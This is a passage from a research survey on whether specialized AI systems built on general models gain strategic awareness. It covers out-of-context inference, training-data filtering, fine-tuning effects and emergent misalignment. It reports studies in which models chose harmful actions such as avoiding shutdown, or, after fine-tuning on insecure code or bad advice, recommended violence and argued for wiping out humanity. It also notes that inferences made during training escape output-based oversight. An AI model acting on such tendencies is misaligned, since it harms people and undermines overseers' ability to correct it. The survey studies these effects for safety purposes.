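They acknowledge several difficulties. It is hard to specify a good transit network without describing the people who ride it. Even more abstract tasks, such as puzzles, contain some information about whoever designed them. Modelling people may also be the best way to do some jobs, or to work out what a vague request means, as Composer 2 has to do with its users' short task descriptions. It also isn't obvious how a superhuman theorem prover with no notion of human values would help anyone bring about a good future.

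*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes STEM AI, a proposal to train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and to inspect its internal workings to make sure it isn't modeling anything else. Such a model might still solve very valuable problems, such as how proteins fold. Protein sequences would meet this restriction on training data, but an ordinary collection of code or papers would not.

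Hubinger raises several objections himself. A model that considers only scientific problems could still create other models that consider the outside world, so developers would also have to control what it creates. The restriction could also make the system much less useful, since it couldn't help with research on aligning AI with people, which requires thinking about people. The system might make matters worse if the technology it produced made advanced AI easier to build without making it safer.

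Neither proposal included an experiment, and both depend on the system not learning what its developers left out. Carlsmith and others have pointed out that a system may infer strategic facts from other data.

### Inferring what the data leave out

Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested whether language models can infer a fact that none of their fine-tuning documents contains. They gave code names to five cities (Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos) and fine-tuned GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, on about 5,000 statements per city. The statements gave only distances and compass directions between the coded city and known cities, such as the distance from "City 50337" to Sydney. All the known cities were at least 2,000 kilometres away, and the researchers added random errors of up to 200 kilometres to the distances.

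A single exact distance would place the unknown city on a circle around the known one. A second circle would usually leave two possible points, and a third would usually identify the right one. The real statements were less precise, so the model had to combine many of them. When asked which city a code name stood for, it gave the right name 56% of the time on average. It also assigned 57% probability to the correct local food in questions with five choices, where the wrong answers came from neighbouring countries. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5.

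The model seems to have worked out the answers during fine-tuning. An ordinary GPT-3.5 that was given up to 200 of the statements in its prompt, and wasn't allowed to reason in writing, did no better than the baseline. Someone who oversees a model by reading its outputs cannot see an inference that it made during training and never wrote down.

In another task, the model saw one coin flip per document and had to learn how biased the coin was. It takes at least 122 flips to distinguish, with 90% confidence, a coin that lands heads 80% of the time from one that lands heads 70% of the time. When asked directly, every model preferred the answer 80%. But the models trained on the more biased coin preferred it more strongly, and this difference was enough to identify which coin a model was trained on for 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models.

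The method also failed in some cases. When the hidden city was Ankara, GPT-3.5 identified it as Istanbul, apparently because it had a strong prior toward famous cities. It had trouble with more complicated mathematical functions, and usually failed to identify which two functions had produced a mixed set of examples. Treutlein and colleagues concluded that models of the time were unlikely to make the much more complex inferences that would matter for safety. GPT-4's better results suggest that this ability may improve with scale, although the researchers caution that the two models may differ in other ways.

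All of these models started with broad knowledge. GPT-3.5 had already learned where Paris is and what people eat there, so it only had to connect a code name to that knowledge. A network trained from scratch on the same statements might learn where City 50337 lies relative to other cities, but could not learn about French food. The experiment is therefore a reason for caution about specialized systems built from general models, but much weaker evidence about systems like the Sokoban agent.

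Berglund and colleagues tested whether a model can act on descriptions it has read. They fine-tuned models on descriptions of seven fictitious chatbots, such as Pangolin, which answers in German. They then asked the models to respond as each chatbot, without repeating the description or giving any examples in the prompt. With many copies of the same descriptions, GPT-3 succeeded at most 6% of the time, compared with 2% before fine-tuning, a difference the researchers attribute to noise. With 300 paraphrases of each description, it succeeded 17% of the time. The best model succeeded 9% of the time when the prompt mentioned only the company that made the chatbot, which required the model to combine facts from two documents.

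Even a weak ability of this kind can affect reinforcement learning. The researchers rewarded a smaller model, LLaMA-7B, for film reviews according to

*R* = positivity of the review (0 to 1) + 10 if the review is in German.

The prompt was in English and did not mention German. A model trained on documents about Pangolin found the bonus, wrote 88% of its reviews in German after 500 steps of RL, and earned an average reward of 9.16. A model trained on the same documents except those about Pangolin never found the bonus and earned about 0.95. Once rewarded, the first model tended to answer in German even when the prompt named a different chatbot. Knowledge that had been nearly useless before RL determined which behaviour RL reinforced.

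More recently, Tice, Radmard and colleagues found such effects on a larger scale in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026). They pretrained language models with 6.9 billion parameters on web text and varied the material about AI in that text. They then told each model that it was an AI assistant and asked it to choose between a safe action and a harmful one, such as avoiding shutdown. When about 1% of the training text was invented documents in which AI systems behaved well in similar situations, harmful choices fell from 45% to 9% on the questions these documents covered, and from 40% to 6% on other questions. Documents about AI systems behaving badly raised harmful choices on the covered questions from 45% to 51% but left them at 40% on the others. The models applied descriptions of other AIs to their own role, at least when they were told in the prompt that they were AIs.

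### Filtering the training text

Developers can try to prevent a general model from learning about a subject by removing documents about it before pretraining. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to remove biology that could help someone make a biological weapon. Their first filter flagged every document that contained at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the pretraining documents. In one version, a trained classifier then reviewed the flagged documents in the last stage of training and kept the harmless ones. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on the remaining text.

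The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on general tests but much worse on questions about dangerous biology. When the questions required them to judge each answer separately, they did no better than chance. They were also hard to retrain, even when the researchers fine-tuned them for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of text about the missing subject. Safeguards that developers add after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning. One such safeguard stopped working even after fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles, which had no such effect on the filtered models.

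This is a strong result for filtering, though 305 million tokens is less than a thousandth of the original training data, and O'Brien and colleagues say that the retraining was not very large in absolute terms. They think an attacker's main obstacle would be finding enough good documents about the missing subject. A developer who wants a coding model to learn about computers is unlikely to have that problem.

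The filtered models could still use facts given in the prompt. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the models answered well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. A coding system often gets facts this way, because it reads instructions, files and web pages as it works. Even if a developer removed every document about AI agents from the training data, the model might read a configuration file stating that it is an agent and that operators will stop it after an hour.

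The knowledge behind strategic awareness may also be harder to filter out than knowledge of biology. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts that come from a small share of the documents, and less well for general tendencies such as toxic language. How to modify a virus is the first kind of knowledge. But a model could learn that people can switch off machines, and that money buys equipment, from novels, manuals and news stories on almost any subject.

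Tice and colleagues filtered text about AI out of a model's pretraining data. Their list of terms covered general discussion of AI as well as hostile fictional machines such as HAL 9000, and it flagged 9.3% of the data. On two sets of questions, the rate of harmful choices fell from 45% to 31% and from 40% to 22%. Each question had two possible answers, so if the filtered model had simply been unable to interpret the questions, its rates should have moved towards 50%. They moved further away, which suggests that filtering changed the model's predictions about how an AI would act.

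The experiment doesn't show that filtering made the model less aware of its situation. The filter left basic knowledge about AI in place, and the researchers told the model in the questions that it was an AI and what it could do. Measuring awareness would require testing the model with prompts that leave out these facts.

### Models that have read only old text

Another way to withhold information is to train only on text from before a certain year. Text written up to 1913 contains nothing about digital computers or language models but plenty about money, war and politics. A model trained on it could therefore learn a lot about how people gain power without learning that anything like itself exists.

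The method works only if the training data contains no text from after the cutoff, and even a reprint with a modern introduction could introduce some. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes two checks on a model called TypewriterLM, using 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025. One measures how improbable a description of each event, together with its year, is under the model. The other tests the model with questions about the events. A correct answer about something that happened after the cutoff may mean that later text leaked into the training data. A wrong answer is harder to interpret, because the training data may include the event even if the model fails to answer correctly.

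*Lüshi-1840* (2026), which describes a model of classical Chinese, avoids questions altogether, because answering them also requires the ability to follow instructions. Instead, the researchers use histories that scholars compiled after the model's cutoff and that describe events year by year, both before and after it. For each year, they calculate

*r* = surprise of the historical model / surprise of Qwen2.5-7B,

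where surprise is the average of −log₂ *p* over all characters, *p* is the probability the model gave to each character, and Qwen2.5-7B is a modern language model. The division matters because some years are harder to predict than others for reasons unrelated to the cutoff, such as unusual names. If *r* rises after the cutoff, the historical model has probably read less about those years.

These checks measure which years a model's training text covers, so a model could pass them and still reason well about unfamiliar machines. A prompt describing a computer, its operator and an off switch would supply much of what the old text lacks, just as the abstracts supplied missing information to the filtered biology models. Researchers could ask a historical model Carlsmith's two questions with and without such a description to find out how much strategic reasoning it can do from knowledge of people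 alone.

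## Why most specialized systems start from general models

Developers can withhold information from a system only if they control everything it learns from. Few developers of specialized systems have that control, because they usually fine-tune a model that already has broad training. *On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) points out that the best models for mathematics and coding can also answer questions about Roman history, home cooking and medical diagnosis. Cursor built Composer 2 from Kimi K2.5, and the developers of the robot controllers RT-2 and OpenVLA also started from general models.

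### Family trees on Hugging Face

Hugging Face is the main website for sharing AI models, and developers who upload a model can record which one they started from. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) collected these records for 1.86 million models and found 191,072 links between a fine-tuned model and its parent, or about one for every ten models. The true number is higher, because many developers leave the record blank. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) examined 317,133 language models on the site and found that more than half had no entry for how their developers made them.

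Ajibode and colleagues trained classifiers to fill in the gaps using each model's configuration file and tags. This raised the number of traceable lines of descent from 31,795 to 131,788, and fine-tuning became the most common pattern, at 56.6% of those lines. Other patterns include merging several models and quantization, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory. The 56.6% figure depends on the classifiers' guesses and is not a share of all models.

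None of these figures counts specialized systems. A fine-tuned model can be as general as the original model, for example if the developer only trained it to follow instructions, and many companies never upload their specialized models. The claim that most specialized systems start from general ones is therefore based on the judgement of researchers such as Michaud and colleagues and on what individual developers report.

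In the Hugging Face data, 52 of 4,121 base models account for 80% of all fine-tuned models, according to *Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace* (2025). Thousands of models with different purposes therefore start their own training with whatever those few base models learned about people and computers. If the developers of a few base models filtered their training text, as O'Brien and colleagues did for biology, they would also affect a large share of the models that others build.

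A developer who fine-tunes a model may know little about its origins. Laufer and colleagues found that some models are nearly 40 generations removed from the original, and that a parent's documentation is on average about twice as long as its child's. They also found that fine-tuned models list far fewer languages than their parents. Developers write these lists themselves, so a short list shows a narrow intended use. But a model that lists only English may still understand French.

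Parameter-efficient fine-tuning specializes a model by training a small set of weights while leaving nearly all of the parent model's weights unchanged. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) found that, in a sample of popular models, those made this way accounted for 8.8% of downloads in 2025, compared with 0.7% in the years up to 2022.

### Driving models built on language models

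Carlsmith thought in 2021 that various self-driving cars plan, but lack strategic awareness only because their models of the world are limited. Developers traditionally built these cars from separate components for perceiving the surroundings, mapping the road, predicting what other road users would do and planning a path. None of these tasks required representing computing power or the company that runs the car.

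Hwang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *EMMA*, describe a research model from the self-driving company Waymo that replaces the separate components of a driving system with a single network. They started with a small version of Gemini, Google's general model, and fine-tuned it on recordings of driving. The model receives video from cameras around the car, an instruction such as "turn left", and the car's recent positions. It outputs the positions the car should pass through over the next few seconds.

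Everything except the video, including the coordinates, is ordinary text. Hwang and colleagues chose this format so that EMMA could reuse as much as possible of what Gemini had learned. For instance, EMMA is better at listing the points that make up each lane of a road when the list includes words and punctuation rather than only numbers. Such changes improved some measures by up to 10%, which Hwang and colleagues attribute to Gemini's training on language.

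One version of EMMA also learned to explain its driving by writing down the important objects in view, what each was doing, and a general decision such as staying at a low speed, alongside its predicted path. This training improved its predicted paths by 6.7%. Once training was complete, however, it made no significant difference whether EMMA gave the explanation before or after the path, and an explanation given afterwards can't have produced the path. The benefit therefore probably comes from training on explanations, and a sensible explanation is weak evidence that EMMA chose the path for those reasons.

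Nvidia's driving model Alpamayo-R1 is also built on a model that handles both images and text, called Cosmos-Reason. According to *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), Cosmos-Reason received extra training on data about the physical world, including driving. On a public test, it answered 66.2% of questions about driving scenes correctly, compared with 62.2% for the best of four general models of similar size and 59.6% for OpenAI's GPT-4V. Specialized training thus added something that general training had not, though the test measures understanding of a scene and not driving.

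Carlsmith's reason for thinking that self-driving cars lack strategic awareness no longer holds for models like these. A car that runs on a descendant of Gemini starts with weights shaped by text about computers, companies and how people switch machines off. It is unclear how much of that influence survives fine-tuning, and neither Waymo nor Nvidia reports asking its model anything like Carlsmith's two questions.

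But the new design may also make planning less likely. The older cars had a component for planning. EMMA learns to reproduce the paths that cars took in recordings, so it is closer to what Zhu calls a policy, even though engineers call its task "motion planning". It could predict a good path without comparing the results of several. EMMA probably has much more of the knowledge required for strategic awareness than the cars Carlsmith had in mind, but there is less reason to assume that it plans. Reinforcement learning on the outcomes of whole journeys would do more to reward looking ahead.

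EMMA is not ready to replace existing systems. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that it can't combine its cameras with radar or lidar, which measures distances with lasers, and that it needs more computing power than conventional models.

### Specialists trained from scratch

Some of the most successful specialized systems were built without a general language model. Leitão Filho, Barros Filho and colleagues (2026), in *Monotropic Artificial Intelligence*, cite AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and GraphCast, which forecasts the weather. They also built a much smaller example, Mini-Enedina, a language model with 37.5 million parameters that does only Timoshenko beam analysis, a standard way of calculating how a beam deforms under a load. They trained it entirely on data from physics simulations and deliberately made it incompetent at everything else.

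Leitão Filho and colleagues report that all of Mini-Enedina's outputs had a valid structure and that its perplexity was 1.08, meaning it gave the correct next token a probability of about 93% on average. Neither figure measures how often the engineering answers are right, and much of any text with a fixed structure is easy to predict. The software that produced the training data can already do the calculations. Mini-Enedina is therefore good evidence that a language model can be very narrow, but weaker evidence that narrow training is enough for problems people can't already solve.

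These three domains have a good deal in common:

- Data are plentiful. Meteorologists have decades of weather records, biologists have measured the shapes of many proteins, and a simulator can generate as many beams as a developer wants.
- The format is closed. AlphaFold 2 takes in a sequence of amino acids and outputs a shape, and it never has to work out what a user meant.
- Errors are easy to measure, because developers can compare each prediction with a measured protein, the weather that followed or the simulator's answer.

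Board games meet all three conditions too, which helps explain why developers could train MuZero from scratch. Coding meets them only in part. Programs are plentiful and tests can check them, but people leave a lot unsaid in their requests.

A system trained from scratch can still know something about people. Leitão Filho and colleagues mention PubMedBERT, a language model trained from scratch on biomedical text. That text comes from one domain but covers patients, hospitals and human behaviour, so it is much broader than Mini-Enedina's training data.

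Leitão Filho and colleagues argue that, for a network of a given size, a specialist should outperform a generalist in its own domain because it doesn't need capacity for anything else. They add that the advantage should grow with the number of domains the generalist covers. But this assumes the domains are sufficiently independent. If learning one task makes another easier, removing the first from the training data can make the specialist worse at the second.

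### Learning a hard task from simpler ones

Michaud and colleagues built an artificial task to show how large this effect can be. The task is based on parity, which is 1 if a list of bits contains an odd number of ones and 0 otherwise. For example, the list 1, 0, 1, 1 contains three ones, so its parity is 1.

Each input consists of 4 control bits and 64 task bits. Each control bit is linked to its own set of 4 task bits, and the network has to learn which ones. If only the first control bit is on, the correct answer is the parity of the first set. There are four simple tasks of this kind, one for each control bit. In the composite task all four control bits are on, and the answer is the parity of all 16 linked task bits. This is the same as

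parity(*p*₁, *p*₂, *p*₃, *p*₄),

where *p*₁ to *p*₄ are the answers to the four simple tasks.

The researchers trained 40 small networks on equal amounts of all five tasks. Of these, 27 learned the composite task within 2 billion examples, most of them within 200 million. The researchers then trained 40 networks on the composite task alone. None learned it within 2 billion examples, even though every example was of that task, compared with one in five in the mixed training.

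Parity is hard to learn because partial progress doesn't improve accuracy. Changing any one of the 16 bits changes the answer, so a network that has found 15 of them still does no better than guessing. There are also about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 bits out of 64, but only 635,376 ways to choose 4. Networks don't try these one by one, but the difference roughly indicates how much easier the simple tasks are. Once a network can do all four simple tasks, it only has to combine their answers instead of learning the parity of 16 bits directly.

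A network with more than one hidden layer (a layer between the input and the output) can calculate the four simple answers in the first and combine them in the second. Michaud and colleagues offer this as one explanation, and it fits what they found when they removed a layer. With one hidden layer, only 19 of 40 networks learned the composite task from the mixed data, and they learned it much more slowly. A further experiment suggested that the number of parameters did not fully explain the difference. Still, 19 is far more than none, and these networks had no second hidden layer in which to combine the answers, so the simple tasks must also help in some other way, which the researchers did not identify.

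The result also bears on Leitão Filho and colleagues' conjecture about the cost of breadth. They suggest that for a fixed computing budget *B*,

*R* × *C* ≤ *f*(*B*),

where *R* is a system's reliability in its domain, *C* is how many domains it covers, and *f* is some increasing function. They have not proved this. Even if it is true, it only sets an upper limit. Reducing *C* raises the reliability that a system could have, but the networks trained on the composite task alone show that training may not get anywhere near the limit.

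Michaud and colleagues call their task "fairly contrived" and say it is unclear whether similarly strong effects occur in real tasks. They write that narrow data are enough in many domains, and that self-driving cars don't need training on a broad collection of text. Their experiment also tested only a very limited kind of breadth. The additions that helped were four components of the composite task, and nothing in the results suggests that unrelated tasks would have helped. A developer who knew the components of a real task could train on those without including broad internet data.

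Hwang and colleagues trained one version of Waymo's EMMA to predict paths, detect objects and map the road. It did at least as well at each task as versions trained on that task alone. However, every version had started from Gemini, so the experiment can't show how well training on several driving tasks would work without a general model to start from.

Developers usually don't know in advance what a task will require. Writing software for a shop might depend on arithmetic, English, some idea of what a refund is, and many things nobody would think to list. Internet text is likely to include most of them. It also includes a great deal about power and institutions, whether or not the task needs it. This is an example of Carlsmith's point that available techniques could bring in abilities nobody had asked for.

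### Scarce data

General models are also useful when there are few examples of the task itself. Ngo made this argument about chief executives, but it applies to more ordinary work too. Even a very large set of driving logs contains few examples of any particular rare event, such as an unusual emergency blocking the road. Hwang and colleagues argue that specialized driving systems have trouble with such events because their training data are limited, and that general models contain knowledge about the world that driving logs don't.

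Developers can measure how much this knowledge helps by training the same network twice on the same data, starting once from random weights and once from a general model. Hwang and colleagues did this with nuScenes, a public driving dataset that provided 18,686 training examples from about six hours of driving. EMMA used two seconds of driving to predict the car's position over the next three. The table gives the average distance, in metres, between its predictions and the car's actual positions.

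| Starting point | After 1 second | After 2 seconds | After 3 seconds | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 0.15 | 0.33 | 0.63 | 0.37 |
| Gemini | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.54 | 0.32 |
| Pretraining on Waymo's own driving data | 0.13 | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.29 |

General pretraining made EMMA better at this task but was not necessary for it. Starting from Gemini reduced the average error by about 14%. The benefit was small after one second, when the car has had little time to change course, and larger after three. The network that started from random weights still matched VAD, an earlier system that used additional labels, and came close to two systems without such labels whose average error was 0.35.

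These are also small differences on an easy test. A difference of a few centimetres over three seconds is weak evidence of how a car would handle a closed road or a confused pedestrian, where general knowledge might matter more. The test also doesn't measure what would happen if the car followed the predicted path and had to deal with the consequences.

Specialized designs can still compete when they have better inputs. On one of Waymo's internal tests, the average error after five seconds was 0.68 metres for EMMA and 0.63 for Wayformer, a model designed to predict motion. EMMA overtook Wayformer only after pretraining on Waymo's much larger dataset, which reduced its error to 0.61, or 0.54 with written reasoning. Another specialized model, MotionLM, did slightly worse than EMMA, at 0.70. This comparison is weak evidence about the value of general pretraining, because MotionLM received lidar-based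 positions of other road users and a detailed road map, while EMMA worked from cameras.

Yuan and Søgaard trained language models on a small number of Othello games and found that general knowledge may not help at all in a closed domain. Data were scarce in both experiments, but knowledge of text and images is relevant to a street and not to a record of Othello moves. Michaud and colleagues found tentative evidence that cutting down a general language model produces a better small specialist than training one from scratch, but their specialists still worked with text.

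Nobody has reported the corresponding comparison for driving with plentiful data. Waymo's collection contains more than 24 million scenes, over a thousand times as many examples as nuScenes, but Hwang and colleagues did not report training a version on it without starting from a general model. EMMA was still improving when they used the whole collection, so even 24 million scenes did not exhaust what it could learn from driving. If the advantage of starting from Gemini shrinks with that much data, a company like Waymo could give up general pretraining with little loss in performance, while a company with six hours of recordings would have a stronger reason to keep it.

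## What narrow fine-tuning keeps and what it changes

When a developer fine-tunes a general model for one job, the model's broad knowledge may survive, disappear, or remain in the weights without affecting normal outputs. This matters for specialized systems such as EMMA and Composer 2, which are built on general models.

Fine-tuning works much like pretraining. The developer runs the model on an example, measures its error *L*, calculates how a small change in each weight *w* would affect that error, and adjusts every weight slightly:

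new *w* = *w* − *η* × (slope of *L* with respect to *w*).

The learning rate *η* is often ten to a thousand times smaller than in pretraining, so the weights stay fairly close to their starting values. The procedure has no step that finds and removes unneeded knowledge. A weight that has no effect on the new examples has a slope of zero, so it doesn't change. Fine-tuning degrades old knowledge that shares weights with the new task.

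Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common form of parameter-efficient fine-tuning, leaves the original weights alone and trains a correction to them. A table of weights *W* becomes

*W*′ = *W* + (*α*/*r*) × *BA*,

where *B* has *r* columns, *A* has *r* rows and *α* sets the strength. The rank *r* limits how many independent directions the correction can use. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights and a rank of 32, the developer trains about 262,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Removing *BA* restores the original model exactly, so all of its knowledge is still stored, even if the adapted model never displays it.

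### Abilities that a little retraining restores

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, tested whether fine-tuning deletes old abilities or only covers them up. They trained small transformers to count the letter *a* in a string, then fine-tuned them to count *b* on strings that always contained one more *b* than *a*. The transformers had rarely practised counting *b*, but they could get the right answer by counting *a* as before and adding one.

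The fine-tuned networks seemed to have kept their ability to count *a*s, even though they now counted *b*s instead. When the researchers deleted 5 to 15 neurons, the networks went back to counting *a*s and got worse at counting *b*s. A probe could also read the number of *a*s from the networks' activations. Jain and colleagues call the small part that fine-tuning added a wrapper.

Language models trained on simple children's stories showed a similar result. One fine-tuning method reduced the share of their stories with a plot twist to 12%. After 30 steps of retraining on stories with twists, the share rose to 56%. A model whose pretraining had included no twists also started at 12% but reached only 31% after the same retraining.

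These networks were small, and in the counting task the old ability provided a shortcut to the new one. Higher learning rates also changed the networks more deeply. O'Brien and colleagues' experiments on dangerous biology support the same conclusion in much larger models. Fine-tuning undid safeguards added after pretraining far sooner than it taught the missing biology to models trained on filtered data.

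### Forgetting and distance from the original model

Fine-tuning can also make a model worse at things it used to do well, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. The loss is often small. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) used LoRA to fine-tune eight open models on each of 13 narrow datasets, then tested them on science questions, school mathematics and instruction following. Averaged over the datasets, six of the models stayed within 1.7 percentage points of their original scores, and the other two lost 5.9 and 6.7 points.

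How much a model forgets during narrow fine-tuning depends partly on the training method. In *supervised fine-tuning*, the model learns to reproduce answers that developers have supplied. In RL, it produces its own answers and learns from their rewards. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared the two methods by training a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, chemistry questions or using software tools, and the robot controller OpenVLA on picking up a can. They trained dozens of models with different settings to compare forgetting at equal skill on the new task. With RL, performance on unrelated tests hardly changed as the new skill improved. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar skill only by losing earlier abilities, most sharply when the new task was mathematics.

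Shenfeld and colleagues found that the best predictor of forgetting was how far the model's answers on the new task had moved from the original model's. They measured this distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a prompt *x*, it is

KL(*π*₀ ‖ *π*) = Σ *π*₀(*y* | *x*) × ln( *π*₀(*y* | *x*) / *π*(*y* | *x*) ),

where *π*₀ is the original model, *π* is the fine-tuned one, and the sum covers all possible answers *y*. The researchers averaged this over the prompts of the new task. The divergence is zero if both models give every answer the same probability. It becomes large when fine-tuning makes an answer rare that the original model often gave.

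A made-up question with two correct answers shows why the methods differ:

| Model | Answer A (correct) | Answer B (correct) | Answer C (wrong) | KL divergence from the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60% | 20% | 20% | 0 |
| After RL | 74% | 25% | 1% | 0.43 |
| After supervised training on answer B | 1% | 98% | 1% | 2.74 |

Both fine-tuned models are right 99% of the time. RL rewards answers A and B equally, so it mainly removes answer C and leaves the model's preference for A in place. Supervised training replaces this preference with one for whichever answer the developers happened to supply, and it changes the model much more.

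To test the relationship more precisely, the researchers trained a small network to recognize clothes and to say whether handwritten digits were odd or even, then retrained it on the digits alone. A curve based on KL divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothes, whichever retraining method they used. The size of the weight change accounted for only 34% to 58%, depending on how they measured it. In the language models, KL divergence accounted for 71%.

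RL causes less forgetting because it keeps the network closer to its original answers. When Shenfeld and colleagues chose correct labels for the digits that were as close as possible to those answers, supervised training caused even less forgetting than RL. A version of RL that learned only from its correct answers retained about as much as standard RL, so learning from mistakes doesn't explain the advantage. They don't know why moving further from the original answers damages other abilities, or whether the relationship holds for the largest models.

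If Composer 2 lost some of Kimi K2.5's general ability, it probably lost more during the continued pretraining on code than during the RL that followed. But even a large fall in test scores wouldn't prove that the knowledge was gone, because the scores would also fall if training had added a "wrapper", a small learned change that hides an ability without removing it. Jain and colleagues tested for this by retraining models briefly and measuring how fast their scores recovered. The same test could show whether Composer 2's missing knowledge was lost or only hidden.

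### Insecure code and unrelated questions

Fine-tuning can also change how a model behaves on subjects far from the training data. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 requests for Python code, paired with answers that contained security flaws. When asked about unrelated subjects, the model sometimes recommended violence as a way to make money or argued for wiping out humanity. The researchers called this *emergent misalignment*.

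The original rates of misalignment depend heavily on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that 20% of answers were misaligned on eight questions the original team had chosen because they showed interesting behaviour, compared with 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, itself a specialized coding model. Neither training on secure code nor training on insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes produced the effect, so the flaws in the code alone don't explain it. The model seems to have learned from what the answers implied about who would write them.

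In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) repeated the experiment with other subjects, fine-tuning GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight fields, including health, law, mathematics and car maintenance. All eight datasets caused broad misalignment, while matching sets of correct answers did not. For example, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for ways to make money quickly.

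Wang and colleagues also trained o3-mini, a reasoning model, using reinforcement learning with a grader that rewarded wrong answers. This caused misalignment too, even though a reward is a single number and contains far less information than a written answer. They infer that broad misalignment is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already represents it.

### Why the behaviour spreads

Wang and colleagues looked for this representation with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. They selected the 1,000 features, out of 2.1 million, that had become most active after training on wrong answers. They then strengthened each one in the ordinary GPT-4o to see which caused misalignment.

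The strongest feature is most active on text in which morally dubious characters speak. Strengthening this "toxic persona" feature made the ordinary model misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The researchers suggest that GPT-4o learned to imitate many kinds of people during pretraining. Becoming more like a malicious character makes the model more likely to give bad advice about cars, so fine-tuning on such advice makes it more like that character in other ways too.

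In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models. Strengthening a single feature caused misalignment in up to 62% of answers. They searched a million web documents for the likely origins of these features and found many stories about villains and domination.

Removing stories about human villains from pretraining might help, but Tice and colleagues' experiment doesn't test this, because their filter removed text about AI and kept those stories. All four of their pretrained models became misaligned after fine-tuning on harmful data, including the one pretrained on invented documents about well-behaved AI. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods on Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment* (2026) reports that more exposure to the unwanted behaviour in pretraining made it spread further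 in an artificial setting where researchers controlled all the training data. On a hard task, the ratio of this spread to the effect on the trained task rose from about 0.20 to 0.37.

Another explanation is that the general rule is easier to learn than the narrow one. A dataset of harmful medical advice fits two rules equally well: "give harmful advice" and "give harmful advice about medicine, but behave normally otherwise". Because the dataset covers only medicine, training on it doesn't penalize the general rule. According to *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, models can learn the narrow rule, but the general one is more stable and more efficient. Experts surveyed beforehand did not predict emergent misalignment.

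*Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy* describes a model trained to give bad medical advice but answer other questions normally. The training penalised KL divergence from the original model on other subjects, so confining the behaviour to medicine required information about how the model should behave on those subjects.

The two explanations are compatible. If pretraining has already produced a feature for malicious characters, strengthening it may be the easiest way to fit the data. Other evidence also suggests that what the model learned before fine-tuning matters. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's activations on particular questions before narrow fine-tuning predicted how aligned its answers to those questions would be afterward.

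### Dispositions and plans

Emergent misalignment concerns what a model tends to do or say. It weakens the assumption that training a system for one task changes only how it does that task, but by itself it isn't evidence of agentic planning or strategic awareness.

In most of the tests, the model gives a short answer or finishes a sentence. Schreiber and Goldstein, for instance, had models complete "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote that it would end the friendship after it was trained on secure code, and that it would track the person down with a gun after it was trained on insecure code. Neither ending shows that the model is planning, just as a business plan written on request would not.

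Some tests do concern power. Wang and colleagues asked models what they would do as ruler of the world, and Schreiber and Goldstein included prompts about control and self-preservation. A violent or domineering answer shows that the model can describe seizing power, which it could have learned from fiction. Giving such an answer also seems a poor strategy for a system that really wanted power, since announcing hostile aims gives its operators a reason to shut it down. Imitation of a villain explains these openly hostile answers better than planning does.

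The finding of emergent misalignment would matter more for a system that already plans and knows about power. Carlsmith's argument requires a motive as well as these abilities, and the finding shows that training on a narrow, flawed dataset can change tendencies relevant to motive. A coding agent with such a tendency could use whatever planning ability it has to act on it, but conversational tests don't measure whether it would.

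### Rates in different models

Emergent misalignment is much less consistent in open models than the first results suggested. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code and, separately, on secure code, then compared the two versions of each model on 240 prompts. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B were significantly more misaligned after training on insecure code than on secure code in both training runs. Larger models tended to be more susceptible, but this trend came mostly from a few models with more than 200 billion parameters.

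Training on reckless medical advice, by contrast, affected all 12 models. Some of this effect is unsurprising, because harmful advice about patients is close to what the test measures. But other kinds of training data have large effects too. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports misalignment in 26.8% of answers to outside questions after training on medical data, 34.5% after financial data and 27.3% after sports data.

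Domingues and colleagues excluded test questions from the same domain as the training data and measured eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination and dangerous advice. For each behaviour they calculated

(rate after training − rate before) / (1 − rate before),

so that 0 means no change and 1 means the worst possible result. The table shows averages over all behaviours and all 13 datasets, with changes in ability and coherence in percentage points.

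| Model | Increase in misaligned behaviour | Change in ability | Change in share of coherent answers |
|---|---|---|---|
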